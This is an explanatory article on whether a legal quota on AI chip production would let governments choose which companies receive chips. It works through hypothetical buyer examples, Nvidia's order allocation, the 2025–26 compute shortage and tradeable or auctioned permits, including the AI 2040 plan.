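# Whether a compute quota lets governments choose who receives AI chips

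## What is a compute quota, and why would it not choose recipients?

A compute quota is a legal limit on how many AI chips companies may make, sell, import or use. "Compute" means the processing power developers need to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Several researchers have proposed quotas as a way to slow AI development, since chips are easier to limit than the other inputs to an AI system. But a limit on the total does not determine who gets the chips that remain legal. In February 2024, nineteen researchers wrote that a quota by itself would give a government almost no say in who gets them. If they were right, a government that wants to keep chips from particular companies needs a different law from one that wants fewer chips in the world.

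### The chips and the firms that make them

A chip is a small slice of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries billions of microscopic transistors. AI developers rely on chips that do many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics; others are custom chips such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In debates about quotas, "AI chip" means these high-end data-centre products, not the processor in a phone. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Demand still exceeds supply.

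Nvidia, the best-known chip designer, owns no factories. It sends its designs to a fab, a plant kept dust-free because a single speck can ruin a chip. Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains that few companies run advanced fabs because each one costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. To print the finest circuits, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The processor must then be packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running at full speed. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and TSMC also does most of the packaging.

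Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which one firm with 90 per cent of the market would contribute alone (90 × 90), and memory scores 4,174. Cloud computing, the renting out of computers, scores only 1,410. A regulator would therefore have only a handful of plants to watch when capping output, though in several countries, but would face a more crowded market if it tried to follow the chips to their users.

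Chips suit a quota because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts them with data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of an AI system. Once someone has published an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so companies can't use the same capacity at the same time, and whoever has the chip in its building can shut everybody else out by disconnecting a cable.

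Counting chips is also feasible, though inexact. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiply the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of a million Google TPUv7 chips, which come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has to rely on financial reports and media coverage, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A regulator with the power to demand production records should get much more precise counts. Ownership is harder to establish. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced a little over three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Hundreds of thousands to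 millions of chips have no known owner.

The unit in which a quota is measured also matters for the law. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the compute in those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Compute per chip therefore rose by roughly a fifth in three months, and a limit on the number of chips would not account for that increase.

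### What a quota can limit

Proposals differ in the point at which the limit applies.

- Production: a ceiling on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may make in a year.
- Exports or imports: in early 2026 the US government was considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips for each Chinese firm, with perhaps a million going to China in total, according to PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco, it seems*, which cites Bloomberg.
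- Ownership: a cap on the hardware any one actor may own and use, for instance 5,000 trillion operations per second, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) translates into five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s.
- Use: a maximum number of operations for any single training run, whoever owns the chips.

The export and ownership examples set a ceiling for each recipient. That stops one buyer from taking everything, but if the ceiling is the same for everyone, the government can't use it to favor one firm over another. A production quota is the clearest example of a quota that doesn't let the government choose recipients, because it has no rule about buyers. This is the kind of quota Sastry and colleagues had in mind.

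Compute quotas are also uncommon in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements, and two include caps on chip production. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback, in case inspectors cannot monitor production or stop smuggling. Such a ban is a quota of zero, so the question of who receives new chips arises only under a higher quota.

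A production quota limits only new chips and leaves existing ones with their owners. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace holds, each year's new chips will have more computing power than all the chips sold before them.

### The claim about selection

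Sastry and colleagues discuss a compute quota as a way to change the overall pace of AI progress. They reason that a government that wants to slow AI could restrict one of its inputs, and that compute is perhaps the easiest input to restrict verifiably. A simple method, they suggest, would be to limit how much compute is produced each year. This would cap the compute anyone could devote to AI and slow its growth, which might give safety research time to catch up.

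Sastry and colleagues call such a quota "crude" and list its drawbacks. Prices would probably rise, which would hurt the buyers who can barely afford compute now. Chipmakers might lose profits and fight the law for years. Producers can sometimes gain from a limit on output, as a cartel does, but Sastry and colleagues think chipmakers already have so much power over prices that a further limit would more likely cost them money. Firms would also invest less in new fabs, so a government that later wanted more chips might have to wait several years for them.

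The last drawback, Sastry and colleagues write, is that a quota "on its own" would not "add to" a government's power to choose which buyers receive chips, except that it might price some buyers out.

Price rationing means that scarce chips go to whoever pays most, because the price rises until demand equals supply. If buyers want 100,000 chips at today's price and the law allows 60,000, sellers can raise the price until buyers give up on 40,000. The government doesn't decide which buyers give up. Selection means that the government decides which actors may receive chips, whatever they are willing to pay. Pricing buyers out is a poor substitute for selection. An official who sets a tight limit can guess that university labs and small companies will drop out first, but can't set a limit that takes chips away from a rich company and leaves them with a poor one.

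Even without a compute quota, shortages price out smaller companies and governments gain power over particular buyers. In February 2026 Prospect described a shortage that had raised prices so far that smaller companies could not compete. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that a new US rule in November gave the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers of certain chips need more safeguards.

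The words "on its own" limit the claim to a law that sets a number and adds no other rules or institutions. A legislature could also issue permits to named holders, who might or might not be free to sell those permits. Or it could create a "compute reserve", a public body that buys most new AI chips and decides when and to whom to resell or lease them. Sastry and colleagues discuss this alternative next.

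Sastry and colleagues claim only that a limit on quantity would not "add to" governments' power to choose who receives compute. This is compatible with governments already having a good deal of that power. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a handful of countries can already determine which countries receive compute because the supply chain is so concentrated. In the passage on quotas, they do not discuss whether scarcity would make an existing power to refuse buyers more effective.

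The paper makes this claim in one sentence and offers no model or case study for it. It also carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, adds that many of the paper's mechanisms have been investigated only briefly. Both that summary and *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) discuss the reserve but not the quota. The economics is simple enough that the claim may well be right, but it is an argument from first principles, and it would be wrong to cite it as a finding.

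### Licensing the manufacturer

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by independent researchers, gives a fuller plan for production quotas. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the training of AI models above a certain size. Under an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers, countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union and Taiwan would allocate production quotas to their domestic manufacturers and could adjust them as risks and demand changed.

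A chipmaker would need a licence, which it could not sell, to produce above a set threshold. It would log each batch of wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into chips, in a tamper-proof record, and inspectors would check that record against factory output and shipping data. A firm that exceeded its quota could face fines, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

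A compute quota restricts the chip maker. A company licensed to produce 100,000 chips can still sell them to whichever customers it likes, and will presumably favour the highest bidders if it wants to make money. The licensing authority gains a little indirect influence over who receives chips if it can divide the total between types of chip. According to Epoch AI, Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs before sales to outside companies such as Anthropic, due in 2026. Allowing more TPUs and fewer Nvidia GPUs would then have favoured Google. This influence weakens once a chip designer sells to any buyer, as Nvidia does.

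Al Ramiah and colleagues propose export controls, separate from the production quota, to determine who can buy chips. Officials would sort buyers into classes, approve or refuse individual sales, and set buyer-specific quotas, so that only trusted actors could purchase powerful chips. A third tool, "offline licensing", would control how the chips are used. Each chip would have a budget of calculations and would stop or slow down after using it up, until an authority renewed its permission. The plan therefore has separate tools for controlling how many chips exist, who gets them, and what the holders do with them, and someone can support the production quota without taking a position on the other two.

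The distinction matters in practice because the companies that receive chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that date, probably more than any other developer. OpenAI rented nearly all of that hardware from cloud providers. If a government approved a sale of chips to Microsoft, OpenAI could therefore end up running its models on them.

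## If a quota is the only rule, who gets the chips?

Under a production quota with no rule about buyers, who gets the chips depends on how sellers set prices. If they sell to the highest bidders, the government controls only how many of the top bidders get chips. If they set prices too low to balance demand with supply, buyers want more chips than the quota allows, and the sellers choose among them. Nvidia says it keeps its prices fixed and makes customers queue, so both cases matter.

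### Four buyers and three quotas

In a hypothetical market, all AI chips are identical and have a list price of $30,000. Developer A wants 500,000 chips and would pay up to $80,000 for each. Developer B wants 300,000 and would pay up to $70,000. A cloud firm wants 400,000 at up to $50,000, and a group of universities wants 50,000 at up to $35,000. All four would buy at the list price, so without a quota they would buy 1,250,000 chips in total.

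Now the government allows only 1,200,000 chips. At the list price, buyers want 50,000 more chips than that, so sellers can charge more. The first buyers to drop out are the universities, when the price passes $35,000. The other three buyers want exactly 1,200,000 chips in total, and they all stay in until the price passes $50,000, when the cloud firm drops out. Any price between $35,000 and $50,000 is therefore what economists call a clearing price, one at which buyers want exactly the quantity available. Bargaining determines the price within that range.

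| Quota | Who gets chips | Range of clearing prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200,000 | A, B and the cloud firm | $35,000 to $50,000 |
| 800,000 | A and B | $50,000 to $70,000 |
| 500,000 | A | $70,000 to $80,000 |

A quota that falls between these numbers fills only part of one buyer's order. Under a quota of 600,000, A gets its full 500,000 and B gets the other 100,000. The price is $70,000, because B would want all 300,000 at any lower price and none at any higher price.

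The pattern holds for any number of buyers. Suppose *v* is the most a buyer would pay per chip and *p* is the clearing price. Buyers whose *v* is above *p* get all the chips they want, buyers whose *v* is below *p* get none, and a buyer whose *v* equals *p* gets whatever is left. Tightening the quota can't lower *p*, so every buyer who gets chips under a smaller quota would also get chips under a larger one, provided that sellers break any ties between buyers the same way each time.

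So no quota gives chips to B without also giving some to A. With four buyers, there are 16 possible groups of recipients, including the group with nobody in it. A government that could choose recipients directly could pick any of these groups, but one that can only vary the quota can reach just five: nobody; A alone; A and B; A, B and the cloud firm; and everyone. With ten buyers, it could reach 11 of 1,024 possible groups.

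Sastry and colleagues allow an exception, that a quota can price some actors out, but this helps only if the government's target is at the bottom of the ranking. A government that wants to keep chips from the cloud firm must also keep them from the universities. One that is worried about A, the richest developer, would have to ban all new chips, because any quota between zero and 500,000 would give A fewer chips and its competitors none. The ranking reflects only what buyers would pay, which may not match how much good they would do with the chips.

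The subset result assumes that what each buyer would pay stays the same when the quota changes, which may not be true. Suppose A and B get chips under a quota of 800,000, as in the table, and the government then cuts the quota to 700,000. Developers who can't buy chips might offer such high rents that the cloud firm would now pay $75,000 per chip. It would then outbid B and take the 200,000 chips that A leaves, although it received none under the larger quota. A developer might also bid more when it knows that a rival would otherwise get the chips. So a smaller quota can in principle let in a new recipient, but this is not much use to a government, because officials would have to predict how the ranking of buyers would change and could not choose the direction.

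### Buyers who cut back gradually

Real buyers usually buy somewhat fewer chips as the price rises, rather than a fixed number at any price up to a limit. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Under a quota, differences in elasticity determine whose share of the chips grows.

Suppose a large developer buys 600,000 chips at $30,000 each and has an elasticity of 0.5, while many small firms together buy 400,000 and have an elasticity of 1.5. If the price doubles to $60,000, the developer buys about 424,000 chips (600,000 × 2^−0.5) and the small firms buy about 141,000 (400,000 × 2^−1.5). A quota of roughly 566,000 would produce this price. Both groups get fewer chips, but the developer's share rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

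For small price changes, each 1 per cent rise in price changes a buyer's share by a percentage equal to the average elasticity minus the buyer's own. The average weights each buyer by the number of chips it buys. In the example the average starts at 0.9, so the first 1 per cent rise increases the developer's share by about 0.4 per cent and cuts the small firms' share by about 0.6 per cent. If every buyer had the same elasticity, they would all cut their purchases by the same proportion and a quota would not change anyone's share.

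An organisation with a fixed budget has a price elasticity of exactly 1. A university with $3 million can buy 100 chips at $30,000 each or 50 at $60,000. As prices rise, it loses share if most other buyers respond less to price than it does, which seems likely at the moment. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026 by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes demand as "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argues that AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost, so the price of compute could rise a long way before customers stopped using them. That multiple is a rough guess, since SemiAnalysis sells price data, helps to arrange rentals, and bases the argument partly on its own experience of using AI tools. Still, customers kept their capacity through large price rises that winter, which is consistent with inelastic demand.

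Buyers' sensitivity to price depends on their substitutes as well as their wealth, so a buyer with a good substitute will cut back sooner than a poorer one without any. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for a shortage of better chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which cites the Financial Times. If a quota covered only data-centre chips, buyers whose work runs tolerably well on such cards would be the first to stop buying the restricted chips.

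### When sellers hold the price down

All of this depends on the price rising. If the quota is 800,000 chips and the chipmaker keeps charging $30,000 a chip, the four buyers order 1,250,000 and the chipmaker cannot fill every order. If it fills 64 per cent of each order, A gets 320,000 chips, B 192,000, the cloud firm 256,000 and the universities 32,000. If it serves customers in the order in which they applied, and A applied last, A gets only 50,000. The chipmaker could also fill B's whole order and refuse A entirely, which no quota could bring about through prices.

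With a quota of 500,000 chips and a fixed price of $30,000, refusing A would also cost the chipmaker nothing, because it could sell every chip to other customers and still collect $15 billion. At a clearing price of $75,000, A would buy all the chips for $37.5 billion. Refusing A would then cost the chipmaker $12.5 billion, because it would have to lower the price to $50,000 to sell the same number to B and the cloud firm. Without a quota, refusing A at $30,000 would mean 500,000 fewer sales and $15 billion less revenue.

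So the scarcity a quota creates can make a chipmaker more willing to turn customers away, as long as the company doesn't raise its price. A government that already had some influence over the chipmaker, through export law or political pressure, could then more easily get a particular buyer refused. The quota gives officials no new legal power, though, and the chipmaker could ignore them.

### How Nvidia fills its orders

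Nvidia's account of its own practice is close to the fixed-price case. In February 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that the company tries to allocate its chips "fairly" and to avoid allocating them unnecessarily (Robison, 2024, in Fortune). He gave more detail in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The customer must then place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders on a first in, first out basis, though it may serve a later customer first if the earlier one's data centre isn't ready. Huang also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to its quoted price even if demand jumps, because it wants customers to be able to depend on it.

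Huang had good reason to describe the process as neutral. The blogger Zvi called this part of the interview "disingenuous" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. The interview gives some reason to doubt Huang's description. He told Patel that CoreWeave, one of the newer companies that rent out GPUs, would not exist without Nvidia's support, and Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in it and guaranteed up to $6.3 billion more. Even if Nvidia fills its orders strictly by date, it can influence who is able to place one.

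Others think that Nvidia's prices were too high for the supply it had, rather than too low. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's hardware had become unaffordable even for major cloud providers just as the company expected a surge in its supply of wafers and memory. Nvidia reportedly responded by financing smaller cloud firms so that they could buy the chips. If that is right, Nvidia at times had too few customers who could pay its price, and it lent money to buyers when it might have cut the price instead.

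Buyers did queue for at least some products. Leon reports in *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply* that Taiwanese manufacturers were quoting 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's B300 chip in late November 2026. The clearest case is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that US rules allow Nvidia to sell to China. Stockton, in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese firms had ordered $70 billion worth at $11,000 each, or more than six million cards. Nvidia expected to deliver roughly 1 per cent of them over the next few months and 700,000, about one in nine of those ordered, by the end of 2027. A seller using price to bring demand in line with supply would have charged far more than $11,000.

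Queues also change what buyers order. Customers have a reason to ask for more chips than they need if a chipmaker fills a fixed proportion of each order, and to order before they can use the chips if it goes by date. Amazon may have ordered early. It used to pay for racks of Nvidia chips when it installed them, but according to a Business Insider report cited in TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason that'll make*, it paid for about $5 billion worth in August 2026 before installation, and some sat in warehouses because the data centres lacked power. Business Insider attributed the change to competition with rivals for scarce Nvidia chips. The commentator Ed Zitron thinks Nvidia is pushing customers to take more chips than they need. Either way, Nvidia was supplying Amazon with chips it could not yet switch on, which seems inconsistent with Huang's statement that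 Nvidia looks at whether a data centre is ready.

Nvidia has also begun to select by nationality. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia verbally told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, and that it cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the 51 per cent rule. Tom's Hardware notes that the rule would ease criticism from US lawmakers. If so, Nvidia, which has more orders than chips, is turning buyers away partly to please a government, though that government can also threaten it with export controls.

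It is hard to say whether Nvidia would still hold its prices down under a permanent quota. In a temporary shortage, a company that expects to sell far more chips in a few years has reason to give up some profit now to keep its customers. If the law capped Nvidia's future sales, loyal customers would be worth less to it, and it would presumably be more tempted to charge as much as they would pay. Competition with other chip designers would still give it a reason to keep prices lower.

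### Memory, packaging and self-supply

Chip designers must themselves queue for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which come from a few suppliers. They secure these largely by committing money early. In PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'*, which covers a March 2026 conference, Huang said that Nvidia had already secured the memory, wafers and packaging it needed. He added that when Nvidia promises to use the output of a new memory plant, the supplier can more or less rely on that promise. A smaller designer can't offer the same assurance, however good its chip is.

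Memory makers have also used price to allocate supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. So Nvidia may have held its own prices steady while its suppliers raised theirs, and server makers then raised the price of complete AI servers by more than the extra cost of the parts. A company buying servers can therefore pay more even if the chip price stays the same.

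The losers upstream were mostly makers and buyers of other products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns of constrained gaming GPU supply* said in February 2026 that a shortage of gaming cards might be due to Nvidia using its reserved production at TSMC for data-centre chips, or to memory makers favouring the memory that goes into those chips. Leon writes that by November Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to expect 20 to 30 per cent fewer gaming chips over three months.

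A legal quota on AI chips would probably reverse this. If the law held output below what the factories could produce, TSMC and the memory makers would have spare capacity, which they could use for gaming cards and phones. They could no longer decide which AI chip designers were able to produce. That influence would pass to whoever held the right to make chips under the quota.

Companies that design their own chips have a further advantage because they don't have to wait for anyone to sell to them. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs. Google also rents computers to others, so it has to divide its compute between its researchers and its customers. In an October 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*, Google's chief executive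 said the cloud business is always giving up some short-term revenue because frontier AI development needs the compute. Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue* adds that Pichai treats enough compute for Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, as non-negotiable.

Microsoft relies mainly on Nvidia's chips, but it also serves itself before its customers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the company's January 2026 earnings call that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and then to research, with the rest going to its cloud business, Azure. Azure had grown by 39 per cent over the year, and Hood said it would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

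Self-supply can be consistent with price rationing. When Google turns down a customer's money to keep a chip for DeepMind, it gives up revenue and acts like a buyer with a very high *v* in the four-buyer example, except that outsiders can't openly bid against it. Under a quota, Google's ability to supply itself first would depend largely on whom the law restricts. If Google had its own allotment of TPUs to produce, it could meet its own needs before supplying anyone else. If the law capped a manufacturer such as TSMC, Google would have to compete with Nvidia for production capacity.

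### Prices and losers in the 2025–26 shortage

No government has imposed a production quota on AI chips, so the best evidence on prices comes from an ordinary shortage. Most of it concerns rents, because cloud firms and their customers renegotiate these far more often than Nvidia changes its prices. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, found that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose nearly 40 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia was by then marketing chips two generations newer, and most observers had expected the H100's rent to fall.

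The rise continued into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm a16z showing that rents had risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the H100.

It is harder to determine how high rents are than whether they are rising or falling. In mid-October 2026, one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks only advertised prices. Its median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings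 change from month to month, so some of the increase for the newest group may come from more expensive models joining it.

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10 per cent in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX, which was trying to rent such chips, saw prices still rising for large blocks with fast networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. If Musk is right, compute is becoming cheaper for small users while frontier developers continue to bid up the price of the large clusters they need.

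Price rationing can return through the rental market after a chipmaker has tried to avoid it. Ko reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* that Nebius, a cloud firm that buys large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, auctioned its computing capacity in October 2026 and that the price per megawatt kept rising. A company can thus obtain chips by waiting in Nvidia's queue, rent them to the highest bidder, and keep the difference between the two prices. The final users are then much the same as if Nvidia had held the auction itself. A government that hoped a fixed price would spread chips more widely would have to stop recipients from renting them out.

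Buyers seeking small numbers of chips lost out. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the providers had nothing left. Some large providers had stopped renting out single servers. Meanwhile, AI developers were signing four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more and renewing their contracts for older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Smaller developers also tried to secure long contracts, and some agreed to pay more than 20 per cent up front.

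Universities were already short of compute. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) write that universities can't afford to buy enough chips for a modern cluster or to rent large numbers of them. They calculate that the main US programme for researchers, the National AI Research Resource pilot, supplied computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 340 times as much at the end of 2025, based on the estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

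Ownership has become more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. This fits the prediction that scarcity favours the buyers least sensitive to price, but it is weak evidence because those companies were also expanding for other reasons, and they rent much of their compute to smaller firms.

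Existing contracts, as well as money, decided who got compute. Microsoft told investors that customers had already contracted for many of its GPUs for most of the chips' useful lives. Pichai said that finding capacity for a new customer in 2027 would be "incredibly difficult", according to Mint. A newcomer with plenty of money might wait years behind customers who would pay less but signed earlier. The four-buyer example leaves out these contracts, which could matter a good deal in the first years of a quota.

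The rents also reflect a shortage of working computers, not just of chips. Amazon's idle racks had chips but no electricity. A quota would instead make power and buildings easier to find, because fewer chips would arrive to use them. The 2026 shortage also happened while the supply of new compute was growing quickly, so a quota tight enough to stop that growth could push prices much higher than any seen so far.

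### Chipmakers' profits and investment

Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to reduce chipmakers' profits, even though it raises prices. The example of the four buyers shows why, and when profits might not fall. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's margin is about 70 per cent, so suppose a chip with a list price of $30,000 costs $9,000 to supply. Suppose too that there is only one chipmaker and it charges every customer the same price.

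| Chips sold | Profit at the list price | Profit at the highest price that sells them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250,000 | $26.3 billion | $32.5 billion (at $35,000) |
| 1,200,000 | $25.2 billion | $49.2 billion (at $50,000) |
| 800,000 | $16.8 billion | $48.8 billion (at $70,000) |
| 500,000 | $10.5 billion | $35.5 billion (at $80,000) |

With no quota, a profit-maximizing chipmaker would sell 1,200,000 chips at $50,000 each. Limiting it to 800,000 would cost it $0.4 billion, and limiting it to 500,000 would cost it $13.7 billion. A firm that can already set its price gains nothing from such a limit, because it could have restricted its output itself.

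The result changes if the chipmaker had been charging $30,000 per chip. A quota of 800,000 chips would then raise its profit from $26.3 billion to as much as $48.8 billion if it raised its price, but cut its profit to $16.8 billion if it did not. A quota on several competing chipmakers could also benefit them because it would let them all raise prices, which each might want to do but be unable to do alone without losing customers to the others.

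Huang put the margin on custom AI chips, the main alternative to Nvidia's, at around 65 per cent, which suggests that Nvidia's rivals also have considerable power over prices and supports Sastry and colleagues. Nvidia's claim that it charges less than the market would bear supports the opposite view. A modest quota might therefore be quite profitable for Nvidia, but a severe one almost certainly would not be. If so, a government should expect strong opposition from chipmakers mainly when the quota is tight enough to slow AI development substantially.

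The effect on investment is easier to predict, and it would extend beyond the fabs to their suppliers. Nvidia could no longer persuade a memory maker to build a plant by promising to use all of the plant's output, because Nvidia would not know how many chips the law would let it make.

If a government relaxed its quota, more chips could take a long time to arrive. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Pichai said the compute Google has today results from decisions made in 2024. Google had that lead time even without a law discouraging anyone from building.

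High prices would still attract investment, but it would go into whatever the quota didn't limit. If the quota limited the number of chips, designers would put more effort into making each one more powerful. If it limited total computing power, they would do better to improve memory or networking, so that customers got more from the same number of operations per second.

A government could partly protect investment by publishing a schedule of rising quotas, so that a company starting a fab now would know how many chips it could sell when the fab opened. But chipmakers would have to believe the schedule. A government that introduced a quota to respond to new risks would want to remain free to change the numbers, and the more freedom it kept, the less reason companies would have to build fabs.

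## Does handing out permits let the government choose?

A government could try to choose who gets chips under a quota by issuing permits, each giving its holder the right to obtain or use a stated quantity, such as one chip. But if holders may sell their permits, the government mostly decides who gets money, and the chips still go to the highest bidders. To choose the recipients, it has to restrict sales, reserve some permits for a particular group, or require more permits per chip from some buyers than from others.

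### Permits that holders can sell

In the earlier example, there are four buyers and a quota of 800,000 chips. If the chips are allocated by price, developer A gets 500,000 and developer B gets 300,000. If the government wants a wider spread, it could give 50,000 permits to A, 300,000 to B, 400,000 to the cloud firm and 50,000 to the universities. The chipmaker would still charge $30,000 per chip and need one permit for each chip it sells.

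A permit is worth what a buyer would pay for a chip, minus that $30,000. This comes to $50,000 for A, $40,000 for B, $20,000 for the cloud firm and $5,000 for the universities. A wants 450,000 more permits than it has, and the cloud firm and the universities together hold exactly that many. They sell to A at a price between $20,000 and $40,000. The cloud firm would keep its permits if the price were below $20,000, and B would start selling too if it were above $40,000.

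| Buyer | Permits received | Permits traded | Chips obtained | Money from trading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 50,000 | buys 450,000 | 500,000 | pays $9 billion to $18 billion |
| Developer B | 300,000 | none | 300,000 | none |
| Cloud firm | 400,000 | sells 400,000 | 0 | gets $8 billion to $16 billion |
| Universities | 50,000 | sells 50,000 | 0 | gets $1 billion to $2 billion |

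The chips end up where an auction would have put them. The universities get $1 billion to $2 billion and no chips. (Inland oil refiners in the United States did much the same with the import tickets they received in the 1960s.)

Even the money that permits bring their first owners depends on the chipmaker's price. The quota rent is the gap between what a scarce chip is worth to buyers and what it costs to supply. If a chip costs $9,000 to supply and sells for $30,000, the chipmaker takes $21,000 of the rent and the permit's first owner takes another $20,000 to $40,000. If the chipmaker raised its price to $50,000, a permit would be worth at most $20,000, and the universities would get no more than $1 billion. At $70,000, the permits would be worthless. A government that wants to compensate the losers by giving them permits therefore also needs a way to hold down chip prices.

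### Auctioned permits and Plan A

If the government auctions the permits, it collects the money itself, and the same buyers get the chips. In the example, selling all 800,000 permits would raise between $16 billion and $32 billion.

Plan A, the main proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would use permits this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres, which delays AI far more capable than humans until 2040. By the early 2030s, AI and robots are making the economy grow so fast that governments limit the production of robots and compute.

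*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes terms under which production may grow at most fourfold a year and the US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. That much compute is about 250 times what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Demand still pushes the price of a permit for one robot to around $200,000, which the reviewer thinks is too low. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend.

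Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described the cap's purpose in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026. He said governments introduce the cap because they fear the destabilising effects of very fast growth, and that it holds economic growth to about one doubling a year. It also raises a great deal of revenue. He didn't present it as a way to choose who receives chips, and he said it was not one of the plan's core principles.

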